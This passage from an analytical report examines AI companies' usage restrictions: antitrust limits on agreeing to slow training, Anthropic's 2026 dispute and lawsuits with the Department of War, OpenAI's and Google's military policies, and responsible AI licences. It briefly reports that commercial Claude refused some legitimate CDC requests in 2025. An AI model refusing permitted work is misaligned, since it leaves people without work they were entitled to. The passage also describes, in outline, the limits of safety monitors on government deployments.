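Another group of plaintiffs objects to slowing down. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in September 2026, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slower pace amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Customers who pay for the best available model lose something if companies agree to improve it more slowly. However, several executives can publicly favour the same policy without having agreed to anything, so the plaintiffs will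 need evidence of an agreement.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A public purpose would be a weak defence if the companies had agreed to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a trade group couldn't substitute its own view of public safety. Two benefit corporations that agreed on a slower pace would face the same objection. Anthropic's training delay carries less legal risk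 because the company decided on it alone.

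## Use restrictions in AI contracts and licences

Anthropic's charter hasn't visibly slowed its training, but the company has refused to let the US military use its models for certain purposes. Such a use restriction applies only after training, so it leaves the model as capable as before. It can slow the capability race only if the company loses customers who would have paid for much of the next training run.

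The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three ways Anthropic backs up such a rule for Claude, its main model. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. These safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to find a fix. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a limited monitor, which cannot intervene and whose results Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's limits on military use therefore depended entirely on the customer complying with them.

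### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's military ban

Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, caused an outcry. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) quotes another part of the pledge, which ruled out technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This was a kind of purpose clause, but Google had written it for itself and could delete it.

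In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. The company explained that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, so domestic politics may have mattered as well as competition with foreign rivals.

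Google's pledge lasted more than six years, long enough to show whether refusing military work holds a developer back. Google launched its Gemini models in that time and was still at the frontier when the pledge ended. Maven also continued, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became its main contractor.

OpenAI's ban was broader. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" (The Intercept, 2024). The new policy still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people, but it dropped the general ban on military work. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (Robson, 2024) said that some national security uses fitted the company's mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA.

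That objection was reasonable, because the old wording would have excluded even defensive work. But the exception soon covered much more than cybersecurity. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

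### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 these terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would select and kill targets without human supervision. The department did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time, and gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month review.

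In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It also said that giving way "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its charter's purpose clause mentions neither weapons nor surveillance, but the company did cite its purpose as a reason to refuse a powerful customer.

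In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Anthropic's leaders that the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns, and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its use restrictions. The district court later noted that the two threats were contradictory, because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

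Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. Anthropic told customers it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here".

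### Two courts, two statutes

The department had relied on two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures later that month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic could reach into Claude once the military had installed it.

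The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation under the second law and reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supplies during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, ruling that it was up to Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

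The vote was two to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the department would not have to accept its terms. Lin emphasised that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. The First Amendment protected Anthropic's criticism of the government, but it does not require anyone to buy a model with conditions attached. If the department had quietly bought from another supplier, Anthropic would have had little to sue over.

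Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A related objection is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

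### Did rivals take the refused work?

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports. The companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) quotes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

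Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved from Claude to other models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in praising the replacements, but the move is direct evidence that other models displaced Claude. Maven had now continued despite refusals by two frontier developers.

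The evidence is less clear about the two uses that Anthropic refused. Anthropic had presumably been willing to do most of the work that moved. OpenAI also says it excludes similar uses, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Military use under a usage policy | "All lawful purposes" |
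| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons |
| Automated decisions | No equivalent in the final dispute | No high-stakes decisions such as social credit |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, plus safety software that OpenAI runs |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the department can use the models only through the cloud. This lets OpenAI run software that checks for forbidden uses, and it means nobody can install the model in a weapon. If this works as described, it is a stronger safeguard than Anthropic had. But Amodei reportedly dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum published in the press. The contract also permits all lawful purposes, so OpenAI might have to argue that its red lines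 allow it to block a lawful request.

Outsiders have little way to tell whether the two refused uses are as restricted as before or whether a rival has accepted them. In a letter to the department, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in its AI contracts.

The dispute also changed how the military buys AI. Michael said the department had been wrong to depend on one model, whoever made it, because the leading developer can change from month to month. Buying from several companies protects the military against losing a supplier. But if the military sends more work to whichever model is ahead, it rewards developers for speed. In Gan's model, that reward is a major cause of the race.

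### Licences on downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cut off a user who breaks the rules, so it has to rely on a licence.

Responsible AI licences (RAILs) are designed to keep the restrictions in force on every copy of a model. BigScience, an international research project, used one for its BLOOM language model in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar licence that year. Users may not, for example, have the model give medical advice or predict whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

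Many developers have adopted such terms. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) reports that around 40,000 software and model repositories had responsible AI licences by the end of 2023. But the terms are often lost when models are reused. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traces models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, into published applications. In 35.5% of these steps, programmers removed restrictive clauses by releasing the result under a more permissive licence. Later users may therefore never learn that a restriction existed, though this doesn't prove that any of them did something forbidden.

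A licensor that discovers a breach may also struggle to enforce the licence in court. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, because a training process rather than a human author sets their values. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to it.

Meta's terms for Llama 2, released in 2023, prohibited military use and espionage. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool built on an early Llama model. After Reuters reported on the paper that November, Meta called any such use unauthorised, but it had no way to switch off a copy running in China. Within days it exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from the ban, the users against whom it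 could most easily have enforced it.

DeepSeek's early model licences forbade military use "in any way", but its R1 model of January 2025 came with the standard MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use. Developers who publish weights compete for users, and companies prefer licences their lawyers needn't study. A restrictive licence therefore puts a developer at a disadvantage unless its rivals have one too.

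Some licence terms address the race itself. Llama 2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and it prohibited using Llama's output to improve other language models. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models. If developers could enforce these terms, lagging developers would find it harder to catch up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a wider lead makes the leader more careful. But the terms exist for commercial reasons, and they are difficult to enforce. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models.

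### What a refusal costs the developer

Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was roughly $33 billion (see Section 9), so losing the contract alone could hardly have affected its training.

The wider punishment threatened to cost Anthropic far more. The company told the court that if the measures stayed in force, it could lose half to all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration.

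Lin's injunction in March limited the damage to Anthropic, which kept building more capable models. On 7 April it announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it around that time. The government was defending its designation of Anthropic in court while discussing how to work with the company's newest model. A frontier developer whose models the government badly wants can probably survive such a dispute, but a smaller company that depends on federal contracts might not. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

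The episode also gives some idea of how much business a purpose mandate would have to remove. One customer's contract, even the Pentagon's, is too small, but a law that closed several large markets to every developer, such as defence, finance and advertising, might reduce the prize enough to change the results of the race models. A private company can't close those markets to its rivals, and if it alone refuses the business, they have more to gain by accepting it.

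### Private terms as drafts for public law

Defenders of use restrictions reply that the restrictions mainly affect norms. A company's refusal shows employees, customers and legislators that a use is controversial, and its contract gives them wording to copy. The Anthropic dispute provides some evidence for this. OpenAI publicly committed to similar red lines and said that several other frontier developers generally shared them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. But Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek all withdrew or loosened broader restrictions on military use between 2024 and 2025. Each company can change its published policy on its own, so the norm is weak under pressure from a valuable customer or a competitor.

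Private rules have occasionally become law. In 2018 Microsoft published principles for its facial recognition business and called for laws requiring human review of important decisions and limiting police surveillance. Washington State passed a law along these lines in 2020. Its sponsor was a state senator who also worked at Microsoft, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which wanted a moratorium, considered the law too weak. A law modelled on a company's rules may suit that company's products, but the Washington law applied to every supplier. By contrast, when Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to American police later that year, police could still buy it from Clearview AI.

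The Pentagon's preferred contract wording, which allows "all lawful purposes", would make a law restricting the use of AI unusually effective, because the wording excludes whatever Congress makes unlawful. If Congress banned AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would apply under every supplier's contract, even if the supplier had never asked for a restriction. The ban would also address the complaint that private executives shouldn't decide how the military operates. It would not slow the training of new models, though.
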